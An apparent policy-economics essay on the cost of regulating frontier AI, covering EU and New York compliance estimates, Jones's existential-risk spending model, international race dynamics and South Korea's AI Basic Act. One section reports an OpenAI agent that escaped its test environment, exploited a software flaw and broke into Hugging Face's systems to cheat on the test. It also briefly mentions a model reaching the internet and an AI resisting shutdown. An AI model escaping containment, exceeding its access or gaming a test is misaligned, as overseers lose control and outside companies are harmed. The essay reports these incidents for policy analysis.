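The total is 17.2 per cent of €170,000. About €11,000 of it pays for 343 hours of work at €32 an hour, and most of the rest pays for a fifth of an extra employee and some security testing. The percentage compares a yearly cost with a one-time development cost, so it would be quite different for a system used for five years.

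Some of the assumptions make the figure too low. Renda and colleagues kept a rate of €32 an hour because it was the EU average for the information and communication sector, although companies told them it was not enough. They left out the fees of outside lawyers and consultants and counted certification separately, at €16,800 to €23,000 per system.

The 17 per cent estimate is too high because of another assumption, that a company does none of the required work already. Most companies at least check that their software is accurate. After allowing for existing practice and for what companies would learn over time, Renda and colleagues expected the cost in 2025 to be €18,629 per unit, or 11 per cent. They also assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk and so have to meet the requirements.

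These qualifications soon disappeared. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, announced a report from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that is often critical of technology regulation. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply from CEPS, the Brussels research institute that led the original study, explains that the think tank had probably applied the 17 per cent to all European investment in AI. The study's higher forecast supports this, since it puts total investment from 2021 to 2025 at €182 billion, and 17.2 per cent of that is €31 billion. With the study's own allowances for high-risk systems and existing practice, the same forecast gives €2.4 billion, about a thirteenth as much.

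The think tank also put the cost for a small company with one high-risk product at up to €400,000. CEPS traces this figure to setting up a quality management system from scratch, which costs at most €330,000, plus €71,400 for a year's maintenance. A company that already has such a system would not pay the setup cost, and one with several products could spread it across them. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) still gives €400,000 and 17 per cent as the upper estimates of compliance costs, without these conditions, to explain why companies might look for loopholes.

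Later figures from industry are hard to check. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE estimates that complying with the Act could cost companies about €3.3 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. Renda and colleagues' upper estimate for 2025 was also €3.3 billion, perhaps by coincidence, but it covered the whole world. Their upper estimate for the EU was €726 million. According to *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, smaller companies can expect to pay about €200,000 a year or more to follow the EU's technical standards, which may number around 35.

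None of this research is about frontier models, and scaling it up gives absurd results. Renda and colleagues assume that if a system costs twice as much, it counts as two units and needs twice the compliance work. A model that cost €1 billion would count as about 5,900 units. Its developer would need 2 million hours of compliance work a year, enough for 1,000 people, and would have to hire nearly 1,200 more. No developer would need to produce the same documents 5,900 times, so the percentage of a model's cost that goes to compliance must fall steeply as models get more expensive.

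### Testing, audits and delay

Estimates of the first-year compliance work under the RAISE Act range from 1,070 to 2,810 hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, that work would cost $214,000 to $562,000, or about 0.04 to 0.11 per cent of $500 million, the revenue at which New York's final law imposes its main duties. If outside lawyers did all the work at $600 an hour, the highest estimate would come to only 0.34 per cent of that revenue.

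This is mostly the cost of paperwork. It leaves out the computing needed to test a model, the fees of outside evaluators and auditors, better protection against theft, sales lost through delay, and the harmless requests that a more cautious model refuses. Rinehart's figures and those of Renda and colleagues are forecasts, and neither set comes from a frontier developer's accounts. A government therefore can't learn from them what it costs to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, audit its developer or hold back a release.

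The omitted costs could easily be larger than the ones in the estimate. Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in $500 million a year and releases it a month late, putting about $42 million of sales at risk. If it permanently loses half of those sales to rivals, the delay costs $21 million, or 37 times as much as the paperwork. The $3 million audit assumed earlier for Illinois would cost five times as much as the paperwork.

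The costs have been partly measured. The Centre for the Governance of AI counted how often developers delayed or withheld models in Britain and the EU, and Moonshot published how much hacking ability it removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro. Converting a count of releases or a test score into money would require information about customers that companies rarely publish.

The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises studies that count only the total cost of compliance. These studies can miss a heavier burden on small firms, costs that companies pass on to consumers, changes in public trust, and market uncertainty. Not all of these effects count against regulation, since greater trust would be a benefit.

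The cost of a narrow duty is easier to estimate than that of a whole law. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that every developer of a frontier model should also release a small copy, trained in the same way, for outside researchers to study. At cloud rates, they estimate that the computing would cost $92,759: $70,053 to train a model with 8 billion parameters, $12,290 to distil the larger model into it, $8,603 for safety training and $1,813 to host it for three years. They put this at about 0.1 per cent of a frontier training budget, or 0.2 per cent with staff. Their estimate is probably low, because they are arguing for the rule. For instance, it leaves out revenue lost if customers use the free copy, though they expect this loss to be small. But critics can check each item, which they can't do with a total produced by a language model.

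### How Charles Jones values the risk

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, starts from the value that American agencies put on preventing a death, about $10 million. On this basis, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's average income in the United States, where GDP per person is about $85,000. If the danger is 20 years away, people could spread the payment over that time by giving up about 5 per cent of their income each year.

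Jones compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans accepted a loss of nearly 4 per cent of GDP, mostly by staying at home and spending less, to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of the people it threatened. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

But $100,000 is the most a person should pay to remove the whole risk, and spending might remove only some of it. Jones therefore uses a formula for the risk that remains after each person spends an amount x:

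δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · exp(−αNx)

Here δ(x) is the probability that AI kills everyone. The first term is the part of the risk that no amount of spending can remove. The second is the removable part, which shrinks quickly at first as spending rises, then more slowly.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Risk if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| φ | Share of the risk that spending could remove | 0.5 | 0–1 |
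| N | Number of people who each spend x | Set to 1 | Fixed |
| α | Effectiveness of each unit of total spending, Nx | Follows from ξ and T | Follows from ξ and T |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one whole year's GDP would eliminate | 0.5 | 0–0.99 |
| T | Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| Value of a life | In years of average consumption | 180 (about $10 million) | 90–270 |

α is related to the last few rows by αN = −T · ln(1 − ξ), which is about 6.9 at the baseline values. Jones then finds the level of spending at which the safety gained from one more dollar is worth as much to people as the consumption they give up for it. The main version gives no weight to future generations. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year and assumes that each further dollar people give up matters more to them when they have less left to spend.

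At the baseline values, the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with numbers drawn at random from the ranges above. The best level averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent. The average rose to 20.7 per cent when Jones let the risk go as high as 10 per cent, and to 18.4 per cent when Jones instead counted one future generation the size of the present one.

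It is best to spend nothing if even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In Jones's model, this is roughly when ξ × T × WTP is below 1. WTP ("willingness to pay") is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. Its baseline value is 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, or if spending could remove only a tenth of it, the product would fall below 1 and it would be best to spend nothing.

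### A mismatch in the baseline

The baseline result does not fit Jones's own price for a life. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of income, or about $134,000 per person. According to the formula, this lowers the risk from 1 per cent to about 0.67 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, so people would be paying about four times what it is worth to them. Britain's ALARP test might require a company to pay that multiple to reduce a high risk to the public, but the spending would fail the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that Jones is using.

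The cause seems to be that the model includes the benefit of ten years' spending but only one year of the consumption people give up for it. Jones's slides for a conference in July 2025 use the same values and the same condition. If people give up consumption for all ten years, T drops out and the best amount to spend is zero when ξ × WTP is below about 1. At the baseline values, that product is 0.3, so the best amount is zero. The first dollar would buy only roughly 40 cents' worth of safety.

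Correcting the mismatch weakens Jones's conclusion but doesn't refute it. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. With a risk of 5 per cent and the other baseline values unchanged, the best spending in the corrected model is about 8 per cent of GDP a year. Cheaper safety would also strengthen the case for spending. If 1 per cent of a year's GDP, rather than all of it, were enough to remove half of the removable risk, the best spending would be about 0.5 per cent of GDP a year even with a total risk of 1 per cent. That spending, roughly $150 billion a year in the United States, would remove almost all of the removable risk.

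### What spending can buy

Most of the answer therefore depends on how well spending works, and there is very little evidence about that. Jones lets ξ vary from 0 to 0.99, meaning from useless to almost perfectly effective spending. Averaging over this range gives a precise figure, but the precision comes from the choice of range. In the slides, Jones lists the effectiveness of spending and how much people already spend among the open questions.

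A year's GDP is also a strange unit for measuring safety research, because there are too few qualified researchers to absorb even a small part of it. The first few billion dollars could do a great deal of good and the next hundred billion very little, in which case returns would fall much faster than in Jones's baseline curve.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises several other objections in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. Lashkari questions the paper's probabilities, which come from survey respondents' guesses. Respondents may be overconfident, give too much weight to vivid scenarios, or react to how the question is phrased. Lashkari also quotes critics who think that people worried about extinction designed the survey in a way that suited their views.

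Uncertainty about the probability is not in itself a reason to spend less. Lashkari notes that a cautious government might choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible probability, which would justify spending more than the average probability would. This is close to the precautionary approach and has the same weakness, because somebody still has to decide which probabilities are plausible.

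For comparison, Lashkari estimates that the United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP on preventing and limiting climate change, and invests about 1 per cent in AI. Under Jones's original baseline, the United States would spend about 16 times as much on making AI safe as on building it. Building less AI would almost certainly be cheaper than spending that much.

### Lives lost to delay

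Jones's spending model leaves out the harm from slowing AI. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops, so a government may be unable to reduce the risk without delaying AI's benefits. If those benefits include better medicine, the delay would also lead to deaths.

Jones studied that trade-off in an earlier paper, which the July slides summarise. Suppose AI would raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year but might kill everyone. People who value extra consumption highly even when they are already rich would accept a 33 per cent risk. Under the more usual assumption that extra consumption loses its value faster, people would accept 2 per cent or less. But if AI also halved the death rate, even quite cautious people would accept a risk of about 25 per cent. Jones explains that only a person's total risk of dying matters, whether the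 cause is cancer or AI.

In a country where 1 per cent of people die each year, AI that halved the death rate would save 0.5 per cent of the population annually. If delaying that AI by a year reduced the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the delay would prevent about as many deaths, on average, as it caused.

Counting deaths this way favors faster AI development. Most of the patients would be old, so each would lose fewer years than an average victim of extinction, and extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing. The medical benefits may also arrive slowly, because new drugs need clinical trials however quickly AI designs them. A government could reduce the conflict between safety and medical progress by restricting the most dangerous general-purpose models while letting medical systems go ahead. The objection is strongest against a pause on all AI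 and weak against a rule requiring developers to publish their test results.

### Public spending and burdens on firms

Jones's model has a single representative person who pays for safety and receives all of its benefits. It does not specify whether the money comes from taxes or from developers, which matters a great deal for regulation. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord had to split that equally, each would owe about $48 billion a year. A tax would spread the cost over the whole population, whose lives are at risk.

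The economist Judith Chevalier also doubts that governments would spend so much. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), she accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly, then looks at American spending on another existential risk, asteroids. She estimates that about $3 billion reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. With 340 million people, that saves about 4,080 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life after ten years have passed.

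Governments may be spending too little on asteroids. Chevalier suggests that the public finds very small probabilities hard to judge, and that countries prefer to rely on one another's spending. Both problems would be worse for AI, because the probability is disputed and a country that refused to slow down could gain economically while others paid for safety. Past spending is a guide to what governments will tolerate, but it does not settle what they ought to spend.

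Like Jones, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without appeal to the far future. They consider this a better basis for policy in a democracy, because giving enormous weight to future people could require extreme sacrifices from the present generation.

Governments have a good economic reason to fund some safety research themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that this research has high initial costs and that rivals can use many of the results without paying, so a company racing for customers will do less of it than society needs. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that the developers jointly own. The insurer could fund research for all its members and charge careless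 ones more, but it would still have to set a price for a risk that experts can't agree on.

There are other precautions that only a developer can take. Publicly funded researchers can discover a better way to detect misuse, but somebody has to make the company install it. For such duties, the break-even method in the Treasury's manual is more useful than a share of GDP. Suppose the RAISE Act's paperwork costs ten developers $562,000 each, or $5.6 million a year in total. At $10 million a life, a catastrophe that kills 51 people would be a $510 million loss, so the paperwork is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of such a catastrophe by at least 1.1 percentage points. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, it only has to lower the yearly chance by about 1 in 180,000.

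So if a government thinks large catastrophes are at all likely, it can justify cheap disclosure rules without settling the argument over Jones's 8 per cent. Expensive rules are much harder to justify by the same calculation. A ban that cost developers $5 billion would have to lower the yearly chance of that epidemic by 0.5 percentage points, and people with different views of AI risk would disagree about whether it could.

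### Joshua Gans's reply

The economist Joshua Gans heard Jones's argument at a conference and replied on his blog. Gans thinks the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is worth too much. He also argues that this value makes the danger smaller, because people would have no reason to destroy something so valuable. In the usual account, as he describes it, the AI would kill people before they could destroy it, so without that threat it would have no reason to attack.

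Many of the feared outcomes do not depend on an AI defending itself, so this argument answers only one story about extinction. Jones also considers a person who uses AI to design a deadlier virus. An AI could also harm people while seeking resources for some other goal, even if nobody threatened it. People can value AI as a whole and still shut down a particular system that misbehaves, which might be enough to make that system resist. Gans agrees that dangerous misuse by people would come before any such superintelligence and deserves more attention.

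Developers can test models, restrict access to the dangerous ones and filter their training data without stopping progress, so the premise about slowing down is also too strong. The market value of AI doesn't show that the present speed of development is best for society, because developers receive the revenue while everyone shares the risk of catastrophe.

### Models of safety research and pacing

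By autumn 2026, economists were modelling the choice between spending on safety and developing AI more slowly, which Jones had left out. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan of Texas A&M University measures the cost in computing power instead of GDP. A laboratory divides its computing between research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers. If a regulator wants more safety research, the laboratory must take computing from capability research or from customers.

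The example starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, and 50 per cent of the computing goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers. Gan assumes a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed, based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Taking computing power from capability research slows development, while taking it from customers leaves the development schedule unchanged. Slower development gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also prolongs the period in which people are using dangerous models and makes customers wait longer for better ones. Halving the computing power for capability research slows that research by only about 29 per cent, because extra computing power has diminishing returns.

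Gan then lets the regulator divert computing from customers, who lose services worth 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the laboratory uses this computing for safety research, and does more of that research early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower. Under the rules Gan tested, slowing capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point.

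For a company with sales of $10 billion a year, two months of services are worth roughly $1.7 billion at market prices. That is about 3,000 times the highest estimate of the RAISE Act's first-year paperwork costs, but far less than the benefits would be worth if they are anything like those in the model. The effect of safety research is again an assumption, though, and Gan presents the results as following from a scenario, not as a forecast.

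Who should give up the computing depends on how much of it customers would get once capability research is finished. If they would get more than about 63.5 per cent, they would lose a lot if the research finished late, so it is cheaper to take computing from them at the start. Capability research should contribute too if customers would get less than that, or if the research uses a large enough share of the computing. Gan cites one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of spending on computing went to purposes other than serving paying customers. On those figures, slowing capability research is the cheaper choice.

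Other economists have modelled the race between companies. Gan describes work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which each company divides its resources between speed and safety. Gan also describes work by Koh and Sanguanmoo on a speed limit that changes as a company learns about the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that faster progress can lower the total risk if standing still is also dangerous. Whether a slowdown helps therefore depends on what people do with the extra time and what other dangers they face meanwhile.

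A regulator who wanted to reserve computing for safety would also have to check how laboratories used it. Officials can measure the amount of computing fairly well, and cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is much harder, because work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful. A company told to use 10 per cent of its computing for safety could meet part of the target by relabelling research it had already planned.

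## Why governments set different limits on cost

New York and Illinois define a catastrophe in almost the same words, but only Illinois makes developers pay for a yearly audit. So a government's definition of harm doesn't determine how much cost it imposes. Limits may also differ because governments protect developers they tax, worry about rivals, judge the risk differently, give way to industry or follow public opinion. These explanations overlap but lead to different predictions about particular countries.

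### Where the developers are

If governments protect the companies they tax, the heaviest duties should come from places with few frontier developers. Illinois and the European Union fit this pattern, since both mostly regulate companies based elsewhere. California, which has most of the leading AI companies, fits in part because it dropped the ban on release and the yearly audit that SB 1047 would have imposed. The state also relies heavily on income tax from well-paid residents, and its Legislative Analyst's Office said in late 2025 that enthusiasm for AI shares was raising tax receipts. A ban on a major release could therefore hurt the state budget as well as the developer.

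But California was the first American state to pass a frontier AI law, while many states with no frontier developer to protect have no such law. Britain, which has few frontier laboratories apart from Google DeepMind, doesn't have one either. China has many developers and requires them to file their chatbots with a regulator.

Location may affect which duties a government chooses more than whether it regulates at all. California accepted duties to publish and report, which rarely keep a product off the market, but gave up a ban on unreasonably risky releases, which could have done so. Location explains little about Illinois, which has much less to lose than California but didn't adopt such a ban either.

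### A race between two countries

Fear of rivals can lead governments to weaken rules they would all like to have. Suppose two countries each have AI developers, and each government chooses strict or relaxed safety rules. Strict rules cost a country *c* a year. If only one country relaxes its rules, it takes business worth *s* from the other. Each country with relaxed rules exposes both countries to an expected loss of *d* each from accidents and misuse, because viruses and cyberattacks cross borders.

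With *c* = 10, *s* = 20 and *d* = 15, in billions of dollars a year, the results are:

| | B is strict | B is relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | A −10, B −10 | A −45, B +5 |
| A is relaxed | A +5, B −45 | A −30, B −30 |

Both governments prefer strict rules in both countries, which would cost each country $10 billion, to relaxed rules in both, which would cost each $30 billion. But each government saves its country $15 billion by relaxing its own rules, whatever the other does. Both therefore relax their rules, and each country loses $30 billion instead of $10 billion.

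In general, a country gains *c* + *s* − *d* by relaxing its own rules, and both countries prefer common rules if 2*d* is greater than *c*. Each therefore gains by relaxing its rules, even though both prefer common ones, when *d* lies between *c*/2 and *c* + *s*, here between $5 billion and $30 billion. If both governments put the expected loss below $5 billion, neither wants rules, and if they put it above $30 billion, each would regulate alone. Rivalry therefore matters most to governments that consider the risk serious but not overwhelming.

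The business at stake, *s*, depends on whom the rules cover. The EU regulates any model sold in its market, so a foreign developer gains no advantage there from lax rules at home. If this reduced *s* to zero, a country in the example would lose $5 billion by relaxing its rules, so it would keep them whatever its rival did. This helps explain why the EU acted without waiting for an agreement. EU developers could still lose customers in other markets, so *s* would not fall all the way to zero.

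A treaty also has to deter cheating. In the example, a country that secretly relaxes its rules gains $15 billion, so the others must be able to detect the cheating and impose a penalty at least as large. Neither the summit declarations nor the White House Accord includes any penalty.

The model fits the Trump administration's argument against state AI laws well. It fits poorly with the June directive on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which took foreign customers away from an American company. China's draft export list would do something similar to Chinese developers. In both cases, officials were willing to impose costs on their own companies to keep a capability away from foreigners. Fear of rivals can therefore make a government stricter if the rule also denies those rivals something.

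### Withheld products and moved investment

Companies often warn governments that rules will drive investment away. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has argued that differing national rules discourage companies from investing in AI, 심 (2026) reports in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*. Yet in October 2025, nine months after South Korea enacted its AI law, AWS pledged to invest at least another $5 billion there. The law evidently did not keep AWS out, though AWS might have pledged more under a milder one.

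Moving a laboratory abroad would not avoid most of these rules. South Korea's law also covers activity abroad that affects the country's market or users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. A developer can escape the law only by giving up Korean customers, which costs more than moving some engineers.

Developers do withhold products, and the gap between the EU and Britain in the Centre for the Governance of AI's count suggests that stricter rules have some effect. But the best-known European cases had little to do with frontier safety. Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones. Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in 2024 after Ireland's data protection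 regulator objected to its plan to train on users' posts, and launched a limited version in March 2025.

These delays disadvantaged European users somewhat, but they are poor evidence about the cost of testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, because both obstacles would have remained even if every frontier safety duty had been repealed. The evidence for large-scale relocation is even weaker, because companies also choose sites based on electricity, staff and customers.

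### The attack on Hugging Face

Governments that think AI is more dangerous should accept higher costs to control it. This prediction is hard to test because governments rarely publish a probability of catastrophe. The July 2026 incident is a partial test because every government learned of it at about the same time.

*OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke out of its closed environment during a security test. According to Stan, the models behind the agent used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's live systems to cheat on the test. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (Claims Journal, 2026).

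The incident brought new calls for regulation in Washington, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*, reports. The White House was monitoring the matter by 23 July, according to Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. Official positions then changed by very different amounts:

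| Government | Position before the incident | What followed by early December |
|---|---|---|
| California | Newsom had vetoed compulsory audits and shutdown powers | He ordered recommendations on both, but added no new duty |
| United States | Voluntary testing agreements | The Accord, also voluntary |
| European Union | Frontier powers due in August, high-risk rules about to be delayed | Both went ahead as planned; the Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic |
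| United Kingdom | No frontier AI bill | A proposed power to inspect some foreign developers, but no general duty to test before release |
| China | Binding rules mainly about content | Stronger warnings and a plan for legislation |

Newsom's change is the clearest, because he came to support duties he had rejected. The July attack was probably not the only cause, since other AI agents also broke into outside systems that year and Mythos had already alarmed officials. The EU is the best example of a position that did not change. Its new powers over frontier developers began days after the attack, but legislators had set that date two years earlier.

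No government in the table had passed a new binding safety law for frontier developers by early December, partly because legislation takes time and partly because of opposition. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026), a self-described sceptic of new regulation wrote the day before the November midterms that federal proposals might get "a more serious hearing" if Democrats won a chamber of Congress. Lorica also notes that OpenAI paused some training in September after another internal model gained limited access to the internet. The company accepted this delay without an order from a regulator.

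Officials could also agree about what happened and still draw different conclusions about whether to restrain developers or fund their own. A Chinese commentator blamed weak American safety rules. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, cited cybersecurity threats that October as a reason to build a Korean frontier model, which is a case for spending more on capability.

Governments also differ in how much evidence they want before acting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that a system can work well until it fails disastrously. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it was destroyed on its tenth. If each flight had a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, the first nine would still all succeed 39 per cent of the time. A few years without a disaster would be similarly weak evidence that frontier AI was safe.

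Like the California Report, they favour rules that produce more evidence. They compared seven jurisdictions, including China, the EU, South Korea and the United States, and found that all had substantial room for more such rules. Even the governments that had imposed the most such rules were not using some fairly cheap ways of learning about the risk.

### Industry money and the demand for evidence

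If political spending helps companies avoid regulation, rules should be weakest where companies spend the most. Some companies spent heavily before the 2026 midterms, though not all on the same side. Leading the Future, a political group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It wants a national AI law to replace state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

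On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future and Meta together had more than nine times that amount. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Public First Action was also seeking other donors, and all these sums date from early in the campaign.

Donors gave Leading the Future $125 million, about 22 times the highest estimate of what ten developers would spend on a year's paperwork under the RAISE Act. That is too much to spend just to avoid the paperwork, so the donors were more likely worried about expensive duties, such as a ban on release, or also wanted other favours from politicians.

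Illinois counts against this explanation, because its House passed compulsory audits with no opposing votes in the middle of that election year. The industry was also divided, so a legislator could back safety rules and still have the support of a large AI company. European companies got only part of the pause they had asked for.

Influence can also work through expert advice, which costs much less than an election campaign. Casper and colleagues examined *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article calling for strong evidence of risk before governments adopted policies that would be hard to reverse. Five of its 17 authors had ties to companies that the article did not disclose. One was Fei-Fei Li, co-founder of the startup World Labs, who had opposed SB 1047 and later helped lead the California Report. The 17 later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations,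 but did not name the companies.

Casper and colleagues compare such demands with earlier campaigns to delay regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965, a cancer doctor urged Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison gives fair reason to question motives, but a person with a financial interest can still be right that evidence is thin. The California Report also doesn't fit the claim of capture well, since it recommended that companies disclose more and report their incidents. Companies have another influence that is harder to avoid, because they hold much of the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong.

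### What people say about slower progress

Most surveys about AI ask whether people are worried or want regulation, and it is easy to say yes to both when the question mentions no trade-off. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. In the results, published as *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*, 80 per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed.

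The result is lopsided partly because of the question's wording. "Data security" could attract people who worry about stolen bank details and have never thought about biological weapons. The question also left out how much slower progress would be and who would lose by it. Support might fall if people had to wait an extra year for a medicine, or if they were told that China would take the lead.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, asked 2,000 American adults that autumn about "superhuman" AI. Sixty-four per cent said either that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable or that nobody should ever develop it. Both surveys came before the attack on Hugging Face.

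Public opinion alone doesn't explain how strictly governments regulate AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a Pew Research Center survey of about 28,000 adults in 25 countries, found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, one of the highest shares in the survey. South Korea had the lowest share, at 16 per cent, yet it has a national AI law and the United States doesn't. Pew's question concerned everyday AI rather than frontier models, which may explain some of the mismatch. Another likely reason is that people can dislike a policy without basing their vote on it.

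### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea is a useful test because it wants to build its own leading models and has a binding law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act's "high-impact" category covers AI used in areas such as hiring, loans, healthcare and energy, so it protects fundamental rights as well as physical safety. One stated aim of the Act is "strengthening national competitiveness", according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's contents list (2026), 17 articles promote the AI industry and ten deal with ethics and trustworthiness.

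| | South Korea | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for frontier safety duties | 10²⁶ FLOP, with other conditions | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Maximum fine | 30 million won (about $20,000) | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Period without fines after the duties began | At least a year, with exceptions | None | One year |

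A developer whose system exceeds the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cited both the European and Californian thresholds, and officials chose the higher one. According to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, these duties apply only if the system also uses state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights.

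When the law took effect, the Korean government believed no model in the world met these conditions, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The duty meant to control the most dangerous models therefore cost developers almost nothing at first.

The fine is also small. At $20,000, it equals about 21 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's account of Article 43, the ministry can fine a developer for breaching the frontier safety duty only if the developer disobeys an order to correct the breach.

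During the grace period, officials generally defer investigations and fines. The International Trade Administration says there are exceptions for serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* also lists national damage as an exception. The ministry has promised to help pay for companies' testing, certification and impact assessments, so taxpayers will bear some of the compliance cost.

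National ambition explains this leniency fairly well. When the ministry published the draft decree, it said the decree would help make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that the government has set aside 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) for a frontier AI programme that starts in March 2027. That is about 157,000 times the maximum fine. An older project aimed to reach 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, but officials now accept that rapid progress abroad has made this harder.

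South Korea also fears depending on its ally, the United States. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) quotes Ha Jung-woo, who helps lead the president's AI council, warning that American export controls on frontier models could return at any time. In the race model, a country relaxes its rules to take business from a rival. South Korea has a further motive to relax its rules, because its hospitals and companies could lose access to models they rely on.

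Industry got part of what it wanted. The ministry refused to suspend the duties but agreed to suspend fines, according to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. A commentary by Financial News (2026) links this grace period to companies' discontent. A company that complies spends the same with or without fines, so the suspension mainly helps companies that ignore the law. ITIF, an American think tank, still objects in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) to the compute threshold and to what it considers excessive reporting. It would prefer the government to judge how AI systems perform.

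*경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다* (김, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend the grace period on fines, which was due to end a month later. The federation argued that fines would cause confusion while the detailed standards remained unsettled. The EU gave much the same reason for postponing its high-risk rules. The argument is reasonable for a small firm unsure how to label AI-generated pictures, but much weaker for a frontier developer that already writes a safety framework for California. The government could extend the grace period for small firms and end it for frontier developers.
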